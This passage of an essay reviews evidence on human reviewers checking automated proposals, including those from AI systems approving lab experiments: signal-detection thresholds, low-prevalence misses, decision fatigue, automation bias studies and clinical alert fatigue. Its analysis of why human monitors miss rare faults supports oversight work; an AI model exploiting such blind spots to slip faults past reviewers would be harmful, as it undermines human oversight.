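Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, and *d′* (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages. It measures how well the reviewer can tell faulty proposals from sound ones, and is distinct from the detection rate *d*. Raising *t* reduces both false rejections and detections.

The threshold that minimises the expected loss is

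*t* = *d′*/2 + ln(*K*)/*d′*,

where *K* is the number of sound proposals per faulty one, divided by the number of times worse it is to pass a faulty proposal than to stop a sound one. For a reviewer with *d′* = 2, this gives the following results.

| Share of proposals that are faulty | Cost of passing a faulty proposal, relative to stopping a sound one | Best threshold | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
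|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | the same | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | the same | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | the same | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 times | 2.1 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 times | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling faulty proposals from sound ones in every row. When faults are rare and missing one is as bad as stopping a sound proposal, the best threshold lets nine in ten faults through, because a lower one would stop too many sound proposals. When missing a fault is 99 times worse, the reviewer should be as suspicious as if half the proposals were faulty. In 1,000 proposals, that means stopping about 158 sound ones to catch eight of the ten faulty ones, which few laboratories would tolerate for long. A reviewer who personally bears only about a tenth of the loss from a missed fault does best with a threshold that catches 44% of faults.

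The theory also helps explain the mammogram results. Readers in England have a low threshold for recalling women, since the programme recalls about five for every cancer it finds. Raising it slightly mostly avoids recalling women with very faint signs, few of whom have cancer. A laboratory reviewer who already stops almost no experiments has few false alarms left to avoid by raising the threshold.

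It matters whether people lose sensitivity during a long watch or only raise their threshold for reporting a fault, because an employer can influence the threshold by changing the consequences of mistakes. A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority. David Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that false alarms in many such experiments are already so close to zero that they can hardly fall further. A higher threshold then shows up only as fewer detections, which looks like lost sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* argues that this objection is too sweeping but agrees that a higher threshold is common.

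A threshold shift explains only part of the low-prevalence effect. Eye-tracking studies show that people often never look at the rare target, and are more likely to dismiss it when they do. Some misses may be slips. Fleck and Mitroff reported in 2007 that people rarely missed rare targets when they could correct their answers, which is an argument for a short delay between approval and the robots starting work.

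The most direct challenge is *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026). The researchers analysed data from 60 people who each searched about 1,400 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. Those searching for the rarer target missed more of them, but once the researchers accounted for mind-wandering, rarity added little to their predictions. They don't claim that mind-wandering is the only cause, and think it likely that rarity both causes mind-wandering and has some effect of its own. Their caution seems right, because people reported their own mind-wandering and the rare targets were ten times as common as in Wolfe's hardest condition.

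If boredom causes most of the errors, more interesting work should help, but slower work apparently doesn't. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Planting test faults among real proposals is a similar remedy. Wolfe's participants searched without seeing a machine's verdict, so these results don't include the errors that wrong machine advice causes.

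### Number of decisions

Decision fatigue is the idea that each decision takes mental effort, so people fall back on easy answers after making many. The best-known evidence is a 2011 study of Israeli parole boards by Shai Danziger and colleagues, which covered 1,112 rulings, according to *Judicial breakfast as an external factor in judicial decision making in courts*. Within each session, the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero, then returned to about 65% after a food break. Refusing parole keeps things as they are, so Danziger and colleagues took this pattern as a sign that tired judges choose the easy option.

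Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last. Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation in 2016 that part of the pattern could arise without fatigue. Favourable rulings take longer, so if judges avoid starting a long case just before a break, the last places in a session fill up with quick refusals. Fatigue may still have affected the judges, but an effect that large now looks very unlikely.

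Other studies found results similar to Danziger's. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. At a Swedish orthopaedic clinic, surgeons scheduled operations for about 40% of the patients they saw first in a half-day shift and 20% of those they saw last. Like the parole study, these studies rely on records of cases whose order the researchers did not control, and the researchers could decide after seeing the data what to count as fatigue.

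Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had the data for *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They used records from a Swedish telephone service where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen. Nurses take calls as they come in, and two shifts overlap in the afternoon. By then, the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls on average, while the afternoon nurses had worked for little more than half an hour and taken about four. If decision fatigue were real, the morning nurses should have given their own most common rating more often. They should also have given higher ratings overall, because a high rating is the safe choice when in doubt.

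Nurses' ratings hardly differed between shifts. The odds of a nurse giving the usual rating were 7% higher on the morning shift, with an interval that included no difference. A second comparison, of calls just before and just after a break, found small differences in the opposite direction to the one fatigue would predict. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

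In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and to 21.1% at around midnight. People who ring a nurse at midnight probably have more urgent problems, so anyone using the time of day as a measure of tiredness could have mistaken this difference for decision fatigue.

The Swedish study is the strongest of these, but its comparisons used far fewer calls than the 231,076 in its data set. The overlap comparison used 9,648, and the comparison around breaks used 3,794. Andersson and colleagues also had no measure of whether a rating was correct, so they could have missed a rise in errors that left the average rating unchanged. A nurse takes about 21 calls in a typical shift, so the study provides some evidence about laboratory reviewers who do 20 careful reviews a day, but very little about those who do 2,000 quick ones.

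### What breaks would help, and what would persist in a campaign review

The evidence for breaks is strongest when a machine sets the pace and the signal soon disappears, as in the clock test. Watching robots on a live camera feed fits that description, but reading proposals at one's own pace is more like reading mammograms. In England, breaks mainly made mammogram readers more suspicious again. They recalled 5% of women at the start of the day, 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes, and 3.2% by the 200th case. The extra recalls brought no clear gain in cancers found. A laboratory could accept some extra false rejections if each required only a second look, but it would have little reason to interrupt a reviewer who wants to carry on.

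A break doesn't make faults more common, so it can't give a reviewer more reason to expect them. It might still help by interrupting mind-wandering, but Dewis and colleagues did not test this. The Swedish results suggest that making a couple of dozen careful decisions does no measurable harm, so a break would have no harm to undo.

Campaign review replaces thousands of decisions with one. The review may take hours, but the reviewer can spread it over several days if the robots aren't waiting for approval.

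Approving experiments in larger units only partly solves the problem of rare faults. Only two of the 480 plates at Ginkgo had a design flaw, but there were six rounds, so one or two of them (17% or 33%) contained a flawed plate. A person approving whole rounds would have had good reason to expect a flaw, but would still have had to find a bad plate among about 80. Larger units make a fault easier to find only if it shows in the plan itself, as a missing limit on volume would.

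Serious faults in the plan may be rare too. If one campaign in 100 has such a fault, a reviewer who examines a campaign every month will see one about every eight years.

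## Experiments on checking machine advice

A laboratory reviewer, unlike the mammogram readers and Wolfe's volunteers, starts from the software's answer, because every proposal is also a recommendation to run the experiment. Automation bias can therefore affect every decision the reviewer makes.

Research on how people check machine advice began in aviation, when computers in airliners took over tasks such as navigation and diagnosing faults. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in simulated flights and traced certain errors to pilots using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively looking for information. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two such errors. A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it, and an omission error is missing a problem because the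 machine did not point it out.

Laboratory reviewers can make both errors on the same proposal. GPT-5 proposed the overfilled plate at Ginkgo, and the validation program passed it without a warning.

### Experiments in flight simulators

Skitka had 80 students operate a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed marked points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid could fail but the gauges and the map were always accurate.

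There were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map showed that these were wrong. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. Yet students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at a little over 80% on average when it was actually 94%.

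Students still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the other 12. At those rates, the aid would improve the total if it failed on fewer than about one event in five. But that calculation weights every event equally, and a laboratory might lose far more from one dangerous proposal than it gains from many good ones.

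Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how a machine's track record affects the person watching it. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft by hand and managed its fuel while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions. For some, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed, which Parasuraman and colleagues called complacency. Some of these people had a consistently poor routine, so the result is about steady performance and doesn't establish that a better record alone makes people complacent.

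Complacency disappeared when people had nothing to do except monitor the system, and they detected failures very well whether or not its reliability was constant. This is a reason to set aside time for reviewing proposals instead of fitting approvals between other jobs, although the experimental sessions lasted only half an hour each.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Experts might resist wrong advice better than students do. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, takes the clearest experimental estimate from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave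 the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns probably overstates the harm, though. The radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so nobody knows how they would have rated the 12 with wrong suggestions on their own. Those 12 may have been harder, and correct suggestions may have raised the scores on the others. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

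Smaller studies with better comparisons suggest that experience can protect people more than this. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On the scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers saw nothing suspicious in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both times, though each group contributed only 30 readings.

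*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainee radiologists on simulated breast-imaging cases. The trainees chose the correct next step for the patient in 84% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was right and 67% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell mainly among trainees in their early years. Like the more experienced trainees, a chemist who knows a reaction well may resist a bad proposal, but that experience will help less if the software proposes chemistry the chemist has never tried.

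Omission errors can be just as large. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers missed a median of 29% when working without AI and 61% when working with it. If the same happened in a laboratory, a manager who had measured how well reviewers work without software would expect only about half as many faults to get past both the software and the reviewers as actually would. The study was small, however, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

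As in the flight simulator, such losses can occur even when machine advice improves results overall. In a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

### The 2025 trial with AI-trained physicians

Checking a chemical protocol requires reasoning, so it is more like making a diagnosis than like a radiologist looking again at a marked spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

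Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians, who did not know which group anyone was in, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three with errors, it averaged about 28 points on those three. The effect may have been larger still for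 physicians who read a wrong recommendation, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

The training evidently did not prevent the errors. It may have reduced them, but as Sánchez points out, the trial could not measure this because every participant had received the training. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested prompts intended to make physicians more careful.

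*Trust or Verify?*, the public registration of the 2025 trial, listed its aim as measuring the extent of automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A mistaken note from a colleague might have lowered the physicians' scores just as much. The objection seems right given the trial's design, which compared wrong machine advice with correct machine advice. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm of being misled, the loss of useful help, and any special deference to machines.

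To isolate the effect of believing that advice comes from a machine, researchers would have to randomly assign people to two groups, give both identical wrong advice, and tell one group that it came from a machine and the other that it came from a person. A third group, given no advice, would show how much wrong advice lowers scores regardless of its source. Suppose people scored 80% with no advice, 68% with wrong advice from a colleague and 65% with the same advice from a machine. Of the 15 points lost with the machine's advice, 12 would be due to the advice being wrong and only three to its coming from a machine.

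### The same mistake from a person or a machine

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already compared machine and human advice in *Do as AI say*, though without a group that received no advice. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a diagnosis written by human experts, which was wrong for two of the eight. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

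Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy in both groups of physicians, and its supposed source made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but it influenced their diagnoses about as much either way. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, and suggests that a laboratory can learn little from asking its reviewers how far they trust the software. However, each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the study could have missed a modest effect of believing the advice came from AI.

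Physicians varied widely in how they handled wrong advice. About 28% of radiologists rejected all of it, and another 28% gave a wrong diagnosis every time they received it. Among the other physicians, the figures were 17% and 42%. None of the characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured predicted who would be misled, so a laboratory would probably have to test its reviewers on proposals with known faults to find out.

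A larger experiment did find a difference between human and machine advice. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to each review a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 on one student exercise. The exercise had five answers, and each teacher had a list showing which were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the rest, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI grader, then measured how far the teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

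When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were 1.39 points from the fair mark on average. The AI label increased that distance by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22% (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). When the suggested mark was too lenient, the average distance was 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, which is not a significant difference. The estimate for lenient suggestions is imprecise, but a combined analysis confirmed that the label's effect depended on whether the suggestion was too harsh or too lenient.

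So the machine label can matter, which is evidence against treating all wrong advice as equivalent, but it was the smaller part of the problem. A teacher who kept the 5 would have been three points from the fair mark. Even teachers who thought a colleague had made the mistake left nearly half of that error in place, although they had the list of correct answers in front of them.

It is unclear why teachers accepted harsh marks from the AI. Goulas and colleagues suggest that the teachers considered it competent, but they rated its ability below a colleague's in both scenarios, and they gave those ratings after marking. The label effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. Staff in an AI-guided laboratory probably resemble these teachers, although the differences between the groups were uncertain.

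Software that proposes a faulty experiment errs by being too lenient, and Goulas and colleagues found no sign that people accept lenient mistakes more readily from a machine. Their result would matter more to laboratories if software screened out experiments and a person checked the rejections.

Changing the label also tests only the effect of what people believe about the source. Real software may write more fluently than a colleague and sound more certain, and it can produce far more proposals. It may not matter much to a laboratory whether reviewers defer to machines or to advice in general, because faulty experiments get through either way, but the distinction does affect the remedy. If reviewers defer to advice in general, hiding that software wrote a proposal would not help.

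### Few decisions and many errors

These experiments show that people defer to wrong advice, but they cannot show how deference changes over thousands of decisions.

| People checking | Decisions per person | Share with wrong or missing advice |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Skitka's flight simulator | 100 | 12% |
| Radiologists rating mammograms | 50 | 24% |
| Physicians reading chest X-rays | 8 | 25% |
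| Physicians with flawed ChatGPT advice | 6 | 50% |
| Greek teachers | 1 | 100% |

At Ginkgo, by comparison, about 0.4% of 480 plates had known design flaws. Researchers use high error rates because, at Ginkgo's rate, a radiologist would have to read almost 2,900 mammograms to see 12 wrong suggestions. But frequent errors give participants more reason to be suspicious, so the experiments may underestimate deference to software that is almost always right. On the other hand, participants knew that a mistake would hurt nobody, which may have made them less careful than at work.

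These experiments didn't involve large numbers of reviews, but the results are still relevant to campaign review. The physicians in the 2025 trial had only six cases and more than 12 minutes for each, and wrong advice still misled them. Fewer and longer reviews therefore don't remove automation bias, particularly if software also writes the plan under review, as it did in the Toronto trial. Gaube and colleagues suggest that seeing advice first may lead people to look for evidence that confirms it, and note that doctors usually ask a colleague only after examining the case themselves. A campaign reviewer could similarly write down the necessary limits before reading the software's draft, but this would be impractical for thousands of individual proposals.

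### Why better software can leave errors that are harder to catch

Better software gives reviewers less incentive to check and makes faults rarer. It also changes what a reviewer should conclude after disagreeing with it. Suppose a reviewer suspects a fault in 80% of faulty proposals and, by mistake, in 5% of sound ones. If a share *f* of proposals is faulty, the chance that a suspicion is justified is

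0.8*f* / (0.8*f* + 0.05(1 − *f*)).

If a second person with the same abilities checks independently and also suspects a fault, the 0.8 and the 0.05 in this formula are squared.

| Share of proposals that are faulty | Chance that one reviewer's suspicion is right | Chance if a second reviewer independently agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 97% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 20% |

A reviewer who disagrees with the software is probably right when one proposal in ten is faulty, but wrong about 98 times in 100 when only one in 1,000 is. After enough false alarms, a sensible person learns to distrust their suspicions and approve, even though they still notice most of the real faults. A laboratory can prevent this by making it easy to request a second check. With one faulty proposal in 1,000, reviewers would request a check on about 5% of proposals, and most of those checks would be unnecessary.

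The errors that remain when software improves may also be of a different kind. Suppose software makes 80 crude and 20 subtle faults in 10,000 proposals, and reviewers catch 90% of the crude ones and 30% of the subtle ones. They stop 78 faults and miss 22. An improved version makes five crude faults and 15 subtle ones. The same reviewers, working just as carefully, stop nine and miss 11. The laboratory is safer because fewer faults get through, but the detection rate has dropped from 78% to 45%. Anyone who assumed that reviewers still caught 78% would expect about four faults to get through, less than half the actual number.

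Checking can also become as hard as doing the work. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can easily verify its output, as when a radiologist looks again at a marked area. A fluent diagnosis is harder to verify because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making one independently. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, and it would apply equally to software that designs experiments its reviewers could not have designed.

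Reviewers may become less able to check through lack of practice. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after its introduction, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so differences between the patients could explain some of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, chemists who approve designs but no longer produce their own could also lose some of the judgement that both kinds of review depend on.

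## Hospital records of overridden alerts and unanswered alarms

No participant in the experiments on machine advice made more than 100 decisions. A family doctor can face more than 5,000 computer prompts in a year, and the software records how the doctor responded to each one. These records show how doctors handle prompts over years of real work, but rarely whether they were right.

### How a drug alert fires

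*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large teaching hospital in Leuven, Belgium, warns doctors about drug interactions. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it for interactions with the patient's other orders from seven days before to seven days after. Hospital experts have sorted the interactions into three groups by severity. For the mildest, the software shows a note that the doctor can open or ignore. A severe interaction triggers a pop-up warning, which the doctor can close without giving a reason. For a very severe one, the doctor must either drop the order or type a reason for going ahead and confirm it with a password. Pharmacists later read these reasons and contact the doctor if a combination looks dangerous.

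Doctors had to type a reason to override a very severe alert, but they still overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 that the software produced over two years. Half of the alerts were about two blood thinners, usually because the patient was switching from one to the other and would not take both at once. The software could not detect a switch because it treated any two orders within a 14-day window as overlapping.

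Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and recommended a change in 453 cases, or 3.2%. Among the 8,159 reviewed overrides for blood thinners, they found 88 in which the patient was due to get both drugs. The doctors were right to override the other 99%, but any of the 88 could have caused serious bleeding.

Override rates are high elsewhere too. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and found a pooled override rate of 79.8% (confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a smaller analysis of 16 studies, found a rate of 90% (85% to 95%). These averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital. Rates in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed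 ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, and in the smaller analysis almost all the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance.

### Reminders, repeats and workload

Clinicians might override so many alerts for two reasons. They may be overloaded, with too much information and too little time to pick out what is relevant, or they may be desensitised and no longer notice a warning they have seen many times. Overloaded clinicians need fewer useless alerts, while desensitised ones might respond to an alert that looks new.

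*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on three and a half years of records from community clinics in and around New York. The 112 clinicians, mostly family doctors, received 1,266,325 reminders, for example that a patient was due for a vaccination, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, and because that rate could hardly fall further, the clearest results are for reminders.

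| Difference between clinicians | Share of reminders accepted | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower | 18% to 40% lower |
| 5 percentage points more repeats | 10% lower | 5% to 14% lower |
| 100 more visits a year | 1% higher | 0% to 2% higher |
| One more drug alert per visit | 91% higher | 39% to 164% higher |

The changes are relative, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept 14% at four.

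The number of reminders per visit affected the share that clinicians accepted, but the number of visits did not. If two clinicians each get 4,000 reminders a year, one over 2,000 visits and the other over 1,000, the second gets four per visit instead of two and, on these estimates, accepts about half as large a share. If the total number of reminders wore clinicians down, the two should accept about the same share.

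The 30% drop may not be due to fatigue, though. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If clinicians have time to act on a fixed number of reminders in each visit, going from 3.2 to 4.2 lowers the share they accept by 24%, which is well inside the confidence interval, without any lapse in attention. The last row of the table also fits the overload theory badly, because more drug alerts should have made clinicians accept fewer reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect a hidden difference between patients, such as how many drugs they take. That is plausible, but hidden differences could equally explain part of the 30%, since the study compared different clinicians and never the same clinician on days with few and many reminders.

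The findings on repeated alerts are more useful for a laboratory. Ancker and colleagues counted a prompt as a repeat if the same clinician had already seen it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, while those who had accepted it overrode 52%. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. A doctor who had a good reason to dismiss a warning in March probably still has it in June, so most of these overrides may have been sensible. But an override rate of 99.9% means the repeats changed almost nothing, and if a patient's condition had worsened by June, the warning would hardly have helped.

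### Whether responses fade over time

Ancker and colleagues looked for desensitisation by following six new reminders from the month they appeared. Only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, had an early peak followed by a fall. By late in the season, many of those patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and three had no clear pattern.

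Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study that did find a decline, Embi and Leonard's *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012). It followed doctors for 36 weeks as software prompted them to refer suitable patients to a clinical trial. The share of prompts that doctors responded to fell from about 50% to about 35%. Referrals fell even faster, according to the trade publication Health Data Management.

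The two results may be compatible. A doctor can put off a request to help with research without harming the patient, and the patients most willing to join a trial may have come forward in the first weeks. The New York clinicians were already getting thousands of prompts a year when the six new ones were added. Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that these clinicians may have been so used to prompts that one more could not noticeably worsen their response. The study also covered only six new reminders, too few to rule much out.

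One very specific alert remained effective for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning that appears when a doctor is about to prescribe a common type of painkiller to a patient whose genes slow its breakdown. Prescribers accepted 60% of these alerts in 2020, 66% in 2022 and 60% in 2024, although the yearly number of alerts rose from 232 to 612. These figures combine all prescribers, so newcomers may have masked a decline in acceptance among the longest-serving.

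Acceptance did depend on whether the patient had taken such a painkiller before. Prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts for patients who had and 96% for those who had not. A doctor learns little from the warning when the patient has already taken the drug without trouble, but may take it seriously for the next patient.

### Why an override rate does not measure fatigue

Doctors are right to dismiss useless warnings, so detecting alert fatigue requires knowing which overrides were mistakes. Researchers have rarely checked. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for an operational definition, meaning a rule for deciding whether fatigue is present. They found only one, which used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides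 were appropriate.

An override rate alone is a poor measure of how many important alerts doctors heed. In the Leuven data, doctors overrode 33,888 alerts and accepted 4,521, an override rate of 88%. If the 3.2% rate that pharmacists found holds for all the overrides, about 1,070 of the overridden alerts deserved action. The doctors would then have heeded 81% of the alerts that deserved action if every accepted alert was among them, but 48% if only 1,000 of the accepted alerts were.

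Studies differ widely in how many overrides they judged to be justified. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. For drug-interaction alerts alone, it ranged from 0% to 95%. In intensive care, according to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, staff override about 90% of interaction alerts and seem to be right in 84% of those cases. Some of the variation between studies must come from the criteria, because each research team drew up its own. Two people applying the same criteria usually agreed, but that doesn't make different hospitals' criteria comparable.

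One study included by Poly and colleagues avoids most of that problem. Nanji and colleagues used one method to judge several types of alert among outpatients. The last column below is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that were inappropriate.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
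| Dose or drug unsuitable for weak kidneys | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but their overrides of kidney alerts were wrong roughly eleven times as often. A manager could not have seen this difference from override rates alone.

Ray and colleagues also argue that if doctors were dismissing alerts because of fatigue, they should dismiss every type at a similar rate. Since the rates differed, doctors may instead have underestimated certain dangers, and the hospital might gain more by making those warnings clearer than by showing fewer of them. This argument has some force, but fatigue could still be a cause, because a tired doctor might still stop for the one kind of alert that has proved useful.

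There is some direct evidence that irrelevant alerts cause mistakes. Ancker and colleagues describe a study in which experts reviewed patients' records to identify inappropriate overrides. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of non-critical alerts on the screen at the same time.

Ray and colleagues propose to measure fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses below an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. They stress that nobody has tested this measure. It would also miss people who were already worn out when the baseline began, as the New York clinicians may have been.

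Even when doctors respond appropriately to alerts, patients may not be safer. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed prescribing but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The estimated odds of a harmful interaction were 14% lower with alerts, with an interval from 44% lower to 34% higher, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible.

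### Alarms at the bedside

Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing, blood oxygen or blood pressure crosses a limit. Alert fatigue in response to these sounds is called alarm fatigue. Intensive care nurses handle an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, according to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, and between 86% and 99.5% of monitor alarms are false. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) reports that a child on an ordinary ward can set off up to 152 alarms a day, of which as few as 1% matter clinically.

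Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. From the recordings, they judged that 13% of alarms about a patient's condition needed action in intensive care and 1% did on the ward. They then timed how long nurses took to reach or look in on a patient when a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, and compared this with how many alarms that needed no action the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

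| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, nurses responded more slowly with each step up in the number of earlier needless alarms. On the ward, the typical response was no slower after 80 needless alarms than after a handful, but the slowest responses became far slower. Ward nurses seem to have kept answering many alarms promptly while leaving others for close to an hour. The study was too small to adjust for how busy each nurse was, and only 27 intensive care alarms fell into the group with the most earlier needless alarms.

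Bonafide and colleagues then ran a larger study on one ward of the same hospital, with 100 patients, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video. This time they could adjust for other influences, and the effect disappeared. As Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports, the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time. Other things did:

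- Nurses with a single patient responded in 3.5 minutes, and those with more than two in 10.6 minutes.
- They took 6.3 minutes when the child was alone and 11.7 minutes when family members were in the room.
- If the same child had already had an alarm that needed action, they took 5.5 minutes instead of 10.7.
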